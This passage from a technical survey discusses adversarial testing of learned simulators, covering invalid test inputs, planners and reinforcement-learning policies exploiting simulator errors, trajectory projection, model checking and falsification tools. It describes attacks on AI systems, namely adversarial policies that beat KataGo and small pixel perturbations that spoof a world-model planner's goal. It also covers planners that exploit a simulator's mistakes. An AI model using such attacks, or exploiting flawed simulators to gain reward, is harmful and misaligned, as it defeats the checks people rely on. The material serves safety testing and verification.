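| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CAPGD's attacks did more damage than CARDIFF's, but its inputs violated the constraints far more. Comparing the methods on attack strength alone would therefore have favoured the one with the most false alarms. CARDIFF needs differentiable constraints and a starting point fairly close to the data. It settled in the wrong valley when it started far away on a two-dimensional test landscape.

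### Invalid samples and misleading likelihoods

A generator can produce inputs that don't belong to any class. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens with five tools that create test images for classifiers. They counted an image as valid if a person could confidently put it in one of the classes, and 220 people judged the images. They also ran two automatic checks on the same images. Each check used an autoencoder trained on the classifier's own training data and rejected images that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly.

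The automatic checks, which test whether an image resembles the training data, accepted 84 percent of the images and agreed with the human judges 78 percent of the time. They disagreed in both directions. Sinvad, a tool that searches a generator's input $z$, produced 20 pictures meant to be of pizza, and the checks accepted all of them. The two people who judged each picture agreed on only ten, and rejected four of those. Another tool, DeepJanus, drew house numbers in plain black and white. The checks accepted at most 1 percent of these, whereas the people accepted 61 percent of those they agreed on.

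Sinvad also often changed what the picture showed. It started from an image of a 5 and counted any other answer from the classifier as a failure, but on house numbers only 9 percent of its valid images still looked like a 5 to the judges. In physics, a search on $\mathcal L_3$ avoids this error, but validity is harder to judge. People can see when an image meant to show a pizza doesn't show one, but hardly anyone can tell by eye whether a turbulent velocity field belongs to a real flow.

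A high likelihood does not guarantee that an input is physically realizable. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihoods from deep generative models are not enough to identify the training data or similar inputs. In the best-known case, a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the photographs. The paper's explanation is that such models capture low-level statistics instead of meaning.

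Even a perfect model can assign a higher likelihood to foreign data than to its training data. Suppose each training example consists of 1,000 independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the foreign data differ only in having standard deviation 0.5. Under the true density of the training data, the average log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is $-500$ for the training data and $-125$ for the foreign data. A fluid field that is too smooth could pass a likelihood check in the same way. Testing for unusually high as well as unusually low likelihood catches the foreign data in this example, and other scores can recognize foreign data better than raw likelihood does.

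### When the generator shares the simulator's gaps

A generator trained on the same data as the simulator may not produce the states where the simulator fails. In LADA, the generator, the learned simulator and the network that predicts the simulator's error all started from the same 2,000 layouts. Those layouts contained only rectangular shapes, so neither the generator nor the simulator learned about diagonal wires. This doesn't matter if the factory forbids diagonals, but if a new process allows them, the search will miss the simulator's errors on them and the simulator will look sound.

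The objection is only partly right. Random outputs of LADA's generator were better training material than fresh layouts from the program that had supplied its examples, giving an error of 2.86 percent against 3.65 percent. The outputs must have contained something that more layouts from the program did not, although this may have been partly the generator's own distortions. In the robot experiments, retraining on scenes from a decoder that had learned from the training images improved control on night images. Neither result shows a search finding a failure in a region without data, and LADA's test layouts followed rules much like those of its training set.

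Explicit constraints can't fill such gaps, because they only remove candidates. Wider training data can, and the generator's training examples don't need answers from the reference solver, which in many fields take the longest to produce. Chips are an exception, because correcting a mask takes hours and simulating it takes seconds. But wider data does not make the outputs valid. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Nexus on dangerous scenes, the share of frames within three seconds of a collision reached 7.2 percent, while about 40 percent of scenes had a vehicle off the road, no better than before.

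The other reply is to use a weaker prior. *Learning Where to Simulate* (Cesar, Dymchenko and colleagues, 2026) does this in a way that avoids most invalid states. Its diffusion model generates the solver's settings, up to 308 numbers that include viscosity and the waves that make up the starting field. The solver then produces the states, so the learned simulator trains only on states that the solver has reached. During training, the diffusion model learns which settings go with a large training error, and proposes settings for new runs with errors between zero and five standard deviations above average. A fixed share of runs still uses settings drawn evenly from the whole allowed range.

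Without correction, such a loop would keep favoring the settings it had already sampled most. Suppose 90 percent of past runs came from region A, where one in ten is difficult, and 10 percent from region B, where half are. Of the difficult runs, 64 percent then come from A, and a model trained on them would keep proposing mostly A, though a run from B is five times as likely to be difficult. Cesar and colleagues therefore give a past run less weight if its settings came up more often than they would under even sampling, and more weight if they came up less often. In the example, this raises B's share of the proposals from 36 to 83 percent. In tests on one-dimensional equations, the correction reduced the worst error by a factor of 1.2.

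On three two-dimensional problems and three kinds of network, with 10,000 solver runs each, the method's loss-based version cut the largest error by an average factor of 1.64 compared with even sampling. It cut the 99th-percentile error by a factor of 1.42 but raised the average error by about 3 percent. The test cases were spread evenly over the allowed settings, which favours even sampling. On cases drawn from the trained generator, the method also had a lower average error, but Cesar and colleagues point out that such a test is biased toward what the generator learned.

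The cap at five standard deviations excludes numerical outliers, but it may also exclude the worst genuine failures. The even sampling is limited to a fixed range. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of chaotic patterns, it covered domain sizes from 10 to 130, so it would have missed any failure at size 140.

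## Planners and policies: searching over actions instead of states

A search restricted to states that a generative model scores as likely can miss the states a planner will steer toward. The generative model gives high scores to states that resemble its training data, whereas the planner ranks plans by the reward the learned simulator predicts, whether or not the data contain anything similar. This mismatch is most dangerous where the simulator overestimates reward.

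Suppose a delivery robot's simulator learned from ten million recorded steps, only one of which crossed a wet ramp. Its prediction of the robot's next position is wrong by 1 cm on an ordinary step and by 1 m on the ramp. On new data like the old, the average error in metres is

$$0.01\times(1-10^{-7})+1\times10^{-7}\approx0.0100001,$$

so the ramp raises the average by about a thousandth of one percent. Now suppose the simulator predicts a safe crossing where the real robot slides off, and that crossing the ramp would save half a minute. A planner that minimizes delivery time will send the robot up the ramp on every trip. A search that excluded states rarer than one in a million would never have looked there.

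Ordinary scatter in the predictions has a similar effect, because the plan with the highest prediction tends to have a large upward error. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that would each earn 10 points. For 990 of them, data are plentiful and the predictions scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other ten pass through places with little data, and their predictions scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 3. The highest prediction will be about 10.3 among the 990 and about 14.6 among the ten. The planner picks one of the ten more than 99 times in 100 and earns about 4.6 points less than predicted. If a more thorough search found 100 such plans instead of ten, the shortfall would grow to about 7.5 points, so searching more thoroughly makes the planner more exposed to the simulator's errors.

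Reinforcement learning is a strong optimizer of this kind. It improves a policy (a rule that chooses an action in each state) by trial and error. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) argue that it will inevitably exploit small inaccuracies in a simulator, and that training the simulator for average accuracy cannot prevent this.

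Engineers can restrict the planner instead of the test. Conservative methods subtract a penalty from the predicted reward when a policy leaves the region that the data cover. A search limited to likely states then examines roughly the states that such a planner will reach. The match is only rough because the penalty acts on predicted states, and the real robot may be in a different state. The test result no longer applies if someone loosens the penalty to improve performance.

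### A game between simulator and policy

Dann and colleagues instead train the simulator against the policy that exposes it most. Write $V_\pi(G)$ for the value of a policy $\pi$ on the real system, meaning its expected total reward when a reward $t$ steps ahead counts by a factor $\gamma^t$ with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Write $V_\pi(F)$ for the value that the learned simulator predicts. The objective is

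$$\min_F\ \max_\pi\ \lvert V_\pi(G)-V_\pi(F)\rvert .$$

One player looks for the policy whose predicted value is most wrong, and the other changes the simulator to shrink that error.

Nobody can try every policy, so the proof reduces the problem to errors of a single step. In the simplest case, each action has one definite result. Fix a policy, let $a$ be its action in state $s$, and write $\delta(s)$ for its real value from $s$ minus its simulated value. The immediate reward is the same in both, so the difference comes from the next state:

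$$\delta(s)=\gamma\bigl[V_G(G(s,a))-V_F(F(s,a))\bigr]=\gamma\,\delta(G(s,a))+\gamma\bigl[V_F(G(s,a))-V_F(F(s,a))\bigr].$$

The last bracket compares the simulated value at the true next state with the simulated value at the predicted one. If that value changes by at most $L_v$ per unit of distance, the bracket is at most $L_v\,e(s,a)$, where $e(s,a)=\lVert F(s,a)-G(s,a)\rVert$ is the one-step error. Applying the equation again at the next real state, and again after that, adds up the errors along the real trajectory:

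$$\lvert V_\pi(G)-V_\pi(F)\rvert\ \le\ \gamma L_v\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a).$$

The weight $d_\pi$ is the occupancy measure. It counts how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ on the real system, with a visit at step $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf 1\{(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)\}\Bigr].$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the occupancies sum to 100. If a long run enters the wet ramp once, at step 20, the ramp has an occupancy of $0.99^{20}\approx0.82$. It then contributes 0.82 to the sum of errors and all the other steps together contribute 0.99, so the ramp accounts for nearly half of the bound even though it supplied one ten-millionth of the data.

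Before the planner exists, its designers can measure the error only on the data they have. The coverage constant $\kappa$ connects the two. It is the smallest number for which

$$d_\pi(s,a)\le\kappa\,d_{\text{data}}(s,a)$$

holds for every policy of interest, where $d_{\text{data}}$ is the share of the data at each state and action. The value gap is then at most $\gamma L_v\kappa$ times the average error on the data. For the ramp, $\kappa$ is at least $0.82/10^{-7}$, or 8.2 million, so an average error of 1 cm guarantees only that the gap is below about 81,000 $L_v$. The average error says something useful about a planner only if the data already cover the places where the planner will go.

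The main theorem starts from the sum of $d_\pi(s,a)\,e(s,a)$. If every step on the real system paid a reward equal to the simulator's one-step error, this sum would be the value of the policy. Calling that value $V_\pi^{\text{err}}$ and taking the largest over all policies gives

$$\max_\pi\lvert V_\pi(G)-V_\pi(F)\rvert\ \le\ \gamma L_v\,\max_\pi V_\pi^{\text{err}} .$$

The maximum on the right is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and standard algorithms can work on it. This is an attractive way to restrict the inputs of an adversarial search, because the policy acts in the real system and so visits only reachable states. The search needs no density model or list of constraints.

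The theorem proves only an upper bound, although Dann and colleagues call the result a duality and describe the two problems as formally equivalent. If the maximum on the right-hand side is small, no policy has a large value gap, which is what a safety argument must show. However, a learning algorithm finds only an approximate maximum, so a small result from it doesn't rule out a large gap.

A large result doesn't prove that a policy can exploit the simulator, either. Two errors may cancel, as when the simulator places the robot 1 m too far forward and then 1 m too far back, or the error may not affect the reward. Dann and colleagues use the example of a television showing static in the background to argue against training for predictive accuracy, but their one-step error has the same weakness. If the simulator cannot reproduce static, the policy with the most error reward may be one that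 parks the robot in front of the television.

The constant $L_v$ can also be a problem, because the proof that it is finite requires $\gamma$ times the factor by which one step stretches small differences, plus a term for the policy's reactions, to be below 1. For the pendulum near its upright position, the stretching factor alone is about 1.37. A good balancing controller may still keep the value smooth, but the proof doesn't cover the states where a tiny error determines whether the pendulum stands or falls.

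### What the error-seeking policy found

In practice the method is a loop:

1. Run the current policy on the real system and record what happens.
2. Train a critic, a network that gives real transitions high scores and simulated ones low scores, with a limit on how steeply the score may change. The difference between the average scores estimates the simulator's error.
3. Adjust the simulator to reduce that difference.
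4. Adjust the policy to collect as much as possible of a mixture of task reward and critic difference.

At the end, the team trains a second simulator by ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the collected transitions, and uses that one. The loop therefore improves the final simulator through the choice of training data.

In one small test, for example, an agent must cross a square from left to right, through a wall with a gap one tenth as high as the square. Inside the gap, wind pushes the agent down at half its top speed. Data from random movement seldom include the gap, though every successful path goes through it. After the first round, the critic showed the largest errors at the wall and in the windy gap. Most samples in the next rounds came from these two places, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

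The team then tried five simulated machines whose dynamics change abruptly in some regions, such as where a foot touches the ground or a joint hits its stop. They deliberately made training data scarce in these regions and tested on states spread evenly over the whole space.

| Machine | Error in sensitive regions, ordinary training | Error in sensitive regions, active sampling | Improvement there | Improvement overall |
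|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.178 | 0.081 | 2.20× | 0.72× (worse) |
| Reacher (two-joint arm) | 0.154 | 0.100 | 1.55× | 1.35× |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.140 | 0.075 | 1.86× | 1.47× |
| Swimmer | 0.383 | 0.205 | 1.86× | 1.53× |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.235 | 0.135 | 1.74× | 1.73× |

The main result is that errors in strategically important regions fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the ordinary simulator trained only on the deliberately skewed data, while the method also received new samples from the missing regions. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary simulator equally many new samples, chosen at random. The experiment also let the method request data from any state directly, so it did not test the advantage of reaching states through actions. For HalfCheetah, the sensitive regions were hardly more difficult than the rest (0.235 against 0.232 overall), and the gain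 there was the same as elsewhere.

A second experiment is more convincing, because both methods took one million steps on the same task and could reach states only by acting. The comparison method collected data with a policy that maximized task reward. The team then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished simulator and tested it on the real task. With error-seeking data, the new policies came close to the best possible reward on all four tasks. With reward-seeking data, the simulator's errors made them fail on three: swinging up a pole on a cart, the pendulum and the reaching arm.

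Giving hard samples too much extra weight in training also did harm. On Hopper, with each sample's extra weight capped at 3, the error in sensitive regions was 0.077. With a cap of 10, it was 0.119 and varied much more between runs, though that was still better than the 0.140 of ordinary training.

### Requiring the adversary to stay competent

An adversary that cares only about error might throw the robot to the ground and keep it thrashing there, since a heap of limbs in contact with the floor is very hard to predict. Dann and colleagues regard this as a waste of samples, because a policy that does the task well never thrashes on the floor. They therefore look for the policy with the largest error among those whose task reward stays above a threshold:

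$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t D(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Bigr]\quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_t r_{\text{task}}(s_t,a_t)\Bigr]\ge V_{\min},$$

where $D$ is the critic's score. In the working version, the threshold becomes a weight $\alpha$ on the task reward:

$$r_{\text{sample}}=\alpha\,r_{\text{task}}+\bigl[D(s,a,s')-\mathbb E\,D(s,a,s'')\bigr].$$

Here $s'$ is the real next state and $s''$ is a simulated one. With $\alpha=0$, the adversary seeks only error, and with a large $\alpha$ it mostly does the task. The experiments weighted error and the task equally.

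The formula with $V_{\min}$ doesn't specify whether to measure the task reward on the real system or in the simulator, but the written procedure runs the policy on the real system and measures the reward there. This choice matters a great deal. The numbers below are invented and assume a threshold of 80.

| Policy | Real reward | Simulated reward | Allowed by a rule on real reward | Allowed by a rule on simulated reward |
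|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful walk | 90 | 92 | Yes | Yes |
| Shortcut that ends in a fall | 10 | 105 | No | Yes |
| Thrashing on the ground | 0 | 5 | No | No |
| Good walk that the simulator underrates | 95 | 20 | Yes | No |

A planner that relies on the simulator will choose the shortcut, because 105 is the highest simulated reward. A rule on real reward would exclude this policy, since a catastrophic exploit has, by definition, a low real reward. A rule on simulated reward keeps it and drops only policies that the planner would have passed over anyway. With that rule, the search never finds the underrated walk, which reduces performance but doesn't put anyone in danger.

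The working version is milder than the table suggests, because a weight discourages bad policies without forbidding them, so a large enough error can still lead the adversary to the shortcut. Early in training the policy presumably falls often, which supplies some data on falls. But both effects weaken as the policy learns its task, and a safety test should not rely on them.

When real steps are scarce, it makes sense to train a simulator without data on what happens after a fall. In a safety test, this omission is harmless only if none of the planner's computations depend on those states. Ending every simulated run at the first fall and subtracting a fixed penalty meets this condition, so the planner cannot exploit a simulator in which a fallen robot slides quickly toward its goal. The test must still cover the moments before the fall, because the planner relies on the simulator to predict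 it.

A fixed penalty, however, makes all falls equally bad, and a robot that must sometimes choose between falling on a carpet and falling down a staircase needs predictions of both. In an aircraft or a power plant, the controller matters most after something has gone wrong, so a test that stops at the first failure would omit the conditions where people most want a reliable simulator. Competence also depends on the task, since a state that ruins one task may be the goal of another, as when someone later asks the robot to lie down and crawl under a table.

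### Projecting a plan onto what the motors can do

An error-seeking policy has to run on the real system or a reference solver. Another way to stay within reachable states is to have a generator propose a whole trajectory and then correct it. *DDAT* (Bouvier, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots to produce good walking plans rather than failures, but an adversarial search could use the same correction.

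Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. The reachable set of $s$ contains everything the robot could do next:

$$\mathcal R(s)=\{f(s,a):a\in\mathcal A\},$$

where $\mathcal A$ is the set of commands the motors accept. A trajectory is admissible if each state lies in the reachable set of the one before it. This set is small and thin. Hopper has 12 state numbers but only 3 motors, so its next states form at most a three-dimensional patch in a 12-dimensional space, and a diffusion model that denoises a sequence of states will almost never hit it exactly.

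The basic correction works forward in time:

1. Start from the known first state $s_0$ and a generated sequence of later states.
2. From the current state $s_t$, run the solver once for every extreme command, in which each motor is at one end of its range. Three motors have $2^3=8$ extreme commands, and the twelve motors of a four-legged robot have 4,096.
3. Take all weighted averages of the resulting states, which form a many-sided solid $\mathcal C(s_t)$.
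4. Make the point of $\mathcal C(s_t)$ closest to the generated next state the new $s_{t+1}$, and repeat.

Because each step finds only the nearest next state, the corrected path can drift far from the proposal. In one Hopper example, an admissible path existed very close to the generated one, but the correction moved away from that path and diverged. A search that relied on this correction would miss failures. If the target were the pendulum's upright position, the procedure would never get past about 12 degrees, because the pendulum has to swing away from the goal first to build up energy.

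Contact with the ground causes an error in the other direction. If one extreme command knocks a cup over and another leaves it standing, their average is a cup motionless at half tilt, which no command can produce. Bouvier and colleagues acknowledge that the averages are safe only when the dynamics are smooth and the time steps are small, but they found that the error did little harm in their tests.

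An improved version of the method has the diffusion model predict actions along with states. One variant searches only near the predicted action. A second discards the predicted states and runs the predicted actions through the solver. A third also runs the actions, but a small network first adjusts each one to bring the result closer to the predicted state. The table gives the results for Walker, a simulated two-legged robot. The error is the average distance from each predicted state to the nearest one the motors could produce. The training data came from controllers that could react to the robot's state and earned a reward of 995.

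| Walker plans | Error per step | Survival rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.31 | 58% | 333 |
| Nearest point, near the predicted action | 0.00054 | 84% | 516 |
| Predicted actions run directly | 0 | 82% | 285 |
| Predicted actions with adjustment | 0 | 86% | 620 |

The second and third corrections guarantee that the motors can produce the trajectory, but the trajectory may still be poor. On Hopper, running the predicted actions directly gave a survival rate of 13 percent, compared with 50 percent for the uncorrected plans.

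The timing of the correction also mattered. Correcting from the first denoising step, when the sequence is still mostly noise, cut Hopper's survival rate to 27 percent, while correcting late or only at the end gave about 65 percent. Including the correction when training the diffusion model did not help. Projection had spoiled the cars' motion in the traffic experiments of Li and colleagues, so the outcome seems to depend on what the projection enforces and when it is applied.

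The team also tested the plans on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree GO2. It had to walk 3 m within a 1 m wide corridor, following a fixed sequence of commands without looking where it was going. It succeeded in 23 of 30 trials with the adjusted actions, compared with 10 of 30 for the uncorrected model. In the uncorrected trials the robot often slipped. Its onboard computer sometimes prevented a fall, but even then the robot was frequently left facing the wrong way and walked out of the corridor. A test that stopped at the slip would have missed the states that made up much of the rest of the trial.

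For an adversarial search, the exact variants suggest dropping the projection and searching over the actions themselves:

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_H\in\mathcal A}\ \lVert F(s_H,a_H)-G(s_H,a_H)\rVert\quad\text{with}\quad s_{t+1}=G(s_t,a_t).$$

Every candidate is reachable from $s_0$, so no one needs to judge whether it looks realistic. Computing each candidate takes $H$ solver steps, and a gradient-based search has to backpropagate through all of them. A search with a short horizon misses states that take longer to reach, such as the top of the pendulum's swing.

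The set $\mathcal A$ also describes only what the motors do. A shove from a passer-by or an oily floor can put the robot into states that no sequence of commands would produce. Even without such disturbances, a real robot leaves its computed path, as the GO2's seven failures in 30 corrected trials show. If disturbances matter, the search must include them as extra actions with their own limits, and setting those limits again requires deciding what is realistic.

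The solver in the constraint must be the reference solver $G$. Bouvier and colleagues assume a perfect simulator and suggest learning one from data where none exists. That may work for planning, but a test of the learned simulator $F$ that also used $F$ to decide what is reachable would be circular, like the energy weights for molecules, where the networks under test supplied the energies.

### Go, where the rules guarantee reachability

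Board games avoid these difficulties because the rules determine exactly which positions can follow from any given position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained policies that won more than 97 percent of their games against the Go program KataGo running at superhuman settings. The policies do not play Go well, but they win by leading KataGo into serious blunders.

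Both players reach the positions in such a game by legal moves and KataGo really loses, so these positions cannot be false alarms caused by impossible states, as can happen in physics. KataGo also knows the rules, so its error lies in its choice of moves rather than in predicting their effects. Strong opponents playing normally do not win this way, so the positions that cause the blunders must be rare in ordinary games. A prior fitted to ordinary games would probably give them low scores, and a search limited to likely positions could easily have missed this weakness.

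Someone who knew the method could still reach these positions easily. Human experts learned it and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help, and the attack worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training. Wang and colleagues also report that the core weakness persisted in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack. When a loop retrains a simulator on the failures found so far, as Dann and colleagues' does, the next adversary may likewise find a variation on those failures.

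Unlike a Go program, a robot usually has no opponent trying to beat it, but a planner that searches for the highest simulated reward tends to exploit the simulator's weak points much as an opponent would. Testing is also easier in Go, because an adversary can play new games in software with perfectly accurate rules, whereas trials on a robot take time and may break it.

### A reachable state in an unfamiliar picture

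Many simulators for robots take camera images as input, and for these, restricting the search to reachable states is not enough to control what the network receives. LeWorldModel, for example, compresses each image to 192 numbers, called its embedding, and predicts how they change when the robot acts. Its planner tries many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted final embedding is closest to that of a goal image. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that changing each pixel of the goal image by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels cut the planner's success rate at pushing a block into place from 87 to 32 percent.

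To direct such an attack, they needed images of the same scene with an object moved, and the obvious way to get them was to render the altered state in a simulator. They tested this method on four tasks by re-rendering unaltered states from the dataset and comparing the embeddings of the original and re-rendered images. The table gives the median squared distance between these embeddings for 50 goal images per task.

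| Task | Same state, rendered again | Object really moved |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.34 | 278 |
| Walking between two rooms | below 0.0001 | 390 |
| Moving a cube | 0.005 | 222 |
| Reacher | 223 | 193 |

On Reacher, rendering the same arm position again changed the embedding more than a real movement of 0.4 radians (23 degrees) did. The new renderer drew the checkerboard floor slightly shifted. The arm position was possible, since it had been recorded, but the image was unlike anything in the training data.

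This restriction distorted the test in both directions. When Bhosikar and colleagues replaced the goal image with the re-rendered version, without any attack, success fell from 56 to 27 percent. An experimenter who had used such images for the attack would have blamed the attack for most of that drop. When both the original and the target images came from the new renderer, the attack looked weaker than it was, covering 60 percent of the squared distance to its target, compared with 82 percent on original images.

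The Reacher search solves this problem by taking each target image from the dataset, using a real frame from the same episode in which the arm was elsewhere. This guarantees that the images are familiar to the model, but it limits the search to arm positions in the recorded episode. The cube search could keep rendering new states because its renderer matched the dataset.

Bhosikar and colleagues treat the drop from 56 to 27 percent as an artefact, which is right for their purpose of testing whether an attack could falsify the arm's position. But the drop also shows that the planner failed without any attacker when the floor pattern shifted, which is physically possible. This failure is a false alarm if the arm will only ever work in front of the original floor, but it matters in a workshop where someone may move the mat or bump the camera.

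## Model checking and robot trials: testing whether a found failure can occur

Restricting a search requires deciding in advance which states matter, and that decision may be wrong. An engineer can instead run a broad search and, for each failure it finds, test whether the real system can reach that failure from an allowed starting state. This question has an exact answer for digital circuits, while the most direct test for a robot is to run it.

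### Replaying a failing path

Model checking automatically analyzes every possible run of a system with finitely many states, such as a digital circuit. Given a requirement, a model checker either proves that it holds on every run or returns a run that breaks it. A circuit with 500 bits of memory has up to about $3\times10^{150}$ states, so engineers first simplify it by merging states into groups. The simplified model has a transition from group A to group B whenever some state in A can move to some state in B. It therefore permits everything the full system can do, so a requirement that holds on all runs of the simplified model also holds for the full system.

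It also permits runs that the full system cannot follow. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, call a failing run of this kind a spurious counterexample, and they use it to improve the simplified model. One of their examples is a traffic light that changes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The requirement is that it always turns red again. Merging green and yellow into a group called "go" gives a model with two states. Because green can change to yellow, the model has a transition from "go" to "go" and can stay there forever. The model checker returns the run red, go, go, go and so on. Replaying it on the real light gives:

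1. The light starts at red.
2. Red can only change to green, which is in "go".
3. Green can only change to yellow, which is also in "go".
4. Yellow can only change to red, which is not in "go", so the real light cannot follow the run any further.

The run breaks inside "go", so the method splits that group into green and yellow. The refined model always returns to red, which proves the requirement. Here the refined model is the same as the full model of the light, but in a large circuit most groups stay merged.

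Another of their examples shows where spurious runs come from. The system has states 1 to 12, merged into four groups of three, and the model checker returns a path through all four groups. The replay stops at state 9 in the third group because state 9 has no transition to the fourth group. The simplified model had a transition between those groups only because of state 7, which is in the same group as state 9 but is not reached by any run. The refinement has to put states 7 and 9 in different groups.

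Finding the smallest suitable split is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, so Clarke and colleagues use a quick approximate one. Each round splits a group of states, and there are finitely many states, so the loop must end in a proof or a real failing run for the requirements the method covers. Two existing model checkers failed on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 bits of memory. The new method simplified 144 variables, refined the model three times and found a previously unnoticed error.

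### Unreachable states in proofs by induction

Unreachable states can also make a proof by induction fail. Such a proof shows that a requirement holds at the start, and that if it holds in one state it also holds in the next. The second part has to cover every state that meets the requirement, including those the system never enters.

In a small example from Bradley's *Understanding IC3*, two numbers $x$ and $y$ start at 1. At every step $x$ grows by 1 and $y$ grows by the old value of $x$. The claim that $y$ never falls below 1 is true, but a proof by induction fails at $x=-1$, $y=1$, because the next $y$ is 0. The program never reaches that state, since $x$ starts at 1 and only grows. Adding the lemma $x\ge0$ to the proof excludes every state with a negative $x$, and the induction then succeeds.

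If $x$ grows by $y$ instead of by 1, the lemma $x\ge0$ can no longer be proved by induction on its own, because a negative $y$ could make $x$ negative. But if $x\ge0$ and $y\ge1$ both hold at one step, both hold at the next, so the proof has to establish them together.

IC3, which Bradley (2011) introduced in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, automates this kind of reasoning for circuits. For each number of steps it keeps a set that contains at least every state the circuit can reach in that many steps. It then works as follows:

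1. Look for a state $s$ in the latest set that is one step away from breaking the requirement.
2. Try to prove that the circuit cannot reach $s$ within that number of steps. The proof produces a short lemma about a few bits, such as "bits 3 and 7 are never both on".
3. If an earlier state leads to $s$ and blocks the proof, work on the earlier state first. A chain that goes all the way back to a starting state is a real failing run.
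4. When no dangerous state remains, add a step and check which lemmas still hold. If two successive sets are the same, their lemmas hold forever and the requirement is proved.

IC3 handles dangerous states one at a time, but each lemma usually excludes many more. In a circuit with ten bits, the lemma about bits 3 and 7 excludes 256 of the 1,024 states. On a difficult problem, IC3 typically makes tens of thousands of small queries to a logic solver and produces hundreds or thousands of lemmas.

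### Proofs about physical states

Some physical constraints are lemmas in the same sense. A rigid rod starts at the right length and keeps it, and a divergence-free flow stays divergence-free. Restricting a search with such a constraint excludes only states that the equations rule out, but there is no such proof for a prior fitted to data.

A lemma can also depend on time, like those in IC3. Take the pendulum with its 1 N·m motor, starting from rest at the bottom, and write its energy in joules as

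$$E=\tfrac12v^2+9.81\,(1-\cos\theta).$$

The motor adds energy at a rate of at most $v$, and $v$ is at most $\sqrt{2E}$. Therefore

$$\frac{d}{dt}\sqrt{2E}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2E}}\,\frac{dE}{dt}\le1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt{2E}\le t .$$

Whatever the motor does, the energy after three seconds is at most 4.5 J, so the bob can rise no higher than 57 degrees. Reaching the upright position takes 19.62 J and at least 6.3 seconds. If an adversarial search reports a failure at 90 degrees after three seconds, the energy bound shows that it is a false alarm. Steady pumping reaches about 36 degrees in that time, so for a failure at 50 degrees we have neither a motion that reaches it nor a proof that it is unreachable.

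Far more states remain undecided in complicated systems. A reference solver, such as the one Dai and colleagues used to label attacked flows, runs forward from a given state, so it does not show how a flow could have reached that state. Running the solver backward rarely works. The fine disturbances that their turbulence damps would grow backward in time by a factor of 2.4 per step, or about 40 million over one turnover time at that rate, so rounding errors would soon swamp the result. Model checking is undecidable for many systems with continuous motion, so no general algorithm exists for them.

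Failing to find a path to the state does not show that the failure is a false alarm. In the pendulum example, suppose each trial holds the motor's torque constant until the bob stops, then picks a new direction at random, for nine half-swings. To reach the top, all nine pushes must go with the motion. The first always does, and each of the other eight has an even chance, so one trial in 256 succeeds. There is about a two-in-three chance that a hundred trials would all miss the top, even though the motor can get there. Circuit designers search more systematically with bounded model checking, which examines every run up to a chosen length. Bradley calls it strong at finding failures but "practically incomplete", since a longer run may still fail.

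### When the search returns a whole history

A search avoids this difficulty if it returns a starting state and a sequence of inputs, as a search over actions does. The reference solver can then replay the sequence, just as the real traffic light replayed the model checker's run.

Menghi, Nejati and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models*, took the idea directly from model checking. Their industrial case is a satellite model that takes about 84 minutes to simulate one day. Its inputs are the temperatures of four components over the day, which the search varies as smooth curves within fixed ranges. The satellite should never point more than 2 degrees away from its target. The method, called ARIsTEO, works in a loop:

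1. Simulate one day with the full model and fit a fast surrogate to the result.
2. Search the surrogate for temperature curves that break the requirement.
3. Replay the worst curves on the full model. If the requirement breaks there too, report a real failure.
4. Otherwise add the new simulation to the training data, refit the surrogate and search again.

ARIsTEO found violations of all three tested requirements in about four hours each, which is enough time for fewer than three full simulations per violation. A standard tool that runs the full model on every candidate found none in four hours. On five small public models, ARIsTEO found 24 percent more violations on average, but the gain was uneven. On one car model, it succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of runs, compared with 4 to 13 percent for the standard tool. On two smart-home models, neither tool found many violations.

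Menghi and colleagues want to know whether the satellite fails, so a curve on which only the surrogate predicts a failure is a nuisance to them. Such a curve is useful for testing the surrogate, though, because the input is an allowed history and the full model showed no violation, so the surrogate is wrong at a reachable input. The opposite error stays hidden because, when the surrogate wrongly predicts that the satellite will point correctly, nothing leads the search to propose that curve and nobody replays it.

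ARIsTEO also lacks two guarantees that model checking has. A fitted surrogate may leave out things the satellite can do, so finding no failure in the surrogate doesn't prove that the satellite has none. Refitting the same formula to more data may not remove the false violation, whereas splitting a group in model checking always removes the spurious run. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes later tools that use the same loop, including two whose surrogates are a finite-state machine and a linear model.

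An engineer can also derive the simplified model from the system itself. *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025) removes the parts of a vehicle's software and physics that do not affect one chosen requirement. The paper reports that the reduced model fails under the same conditions as a full physics simulation. Such a model needs less checking, but only for the requirement used to reduce it.

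### Sixty perturbations on a rover

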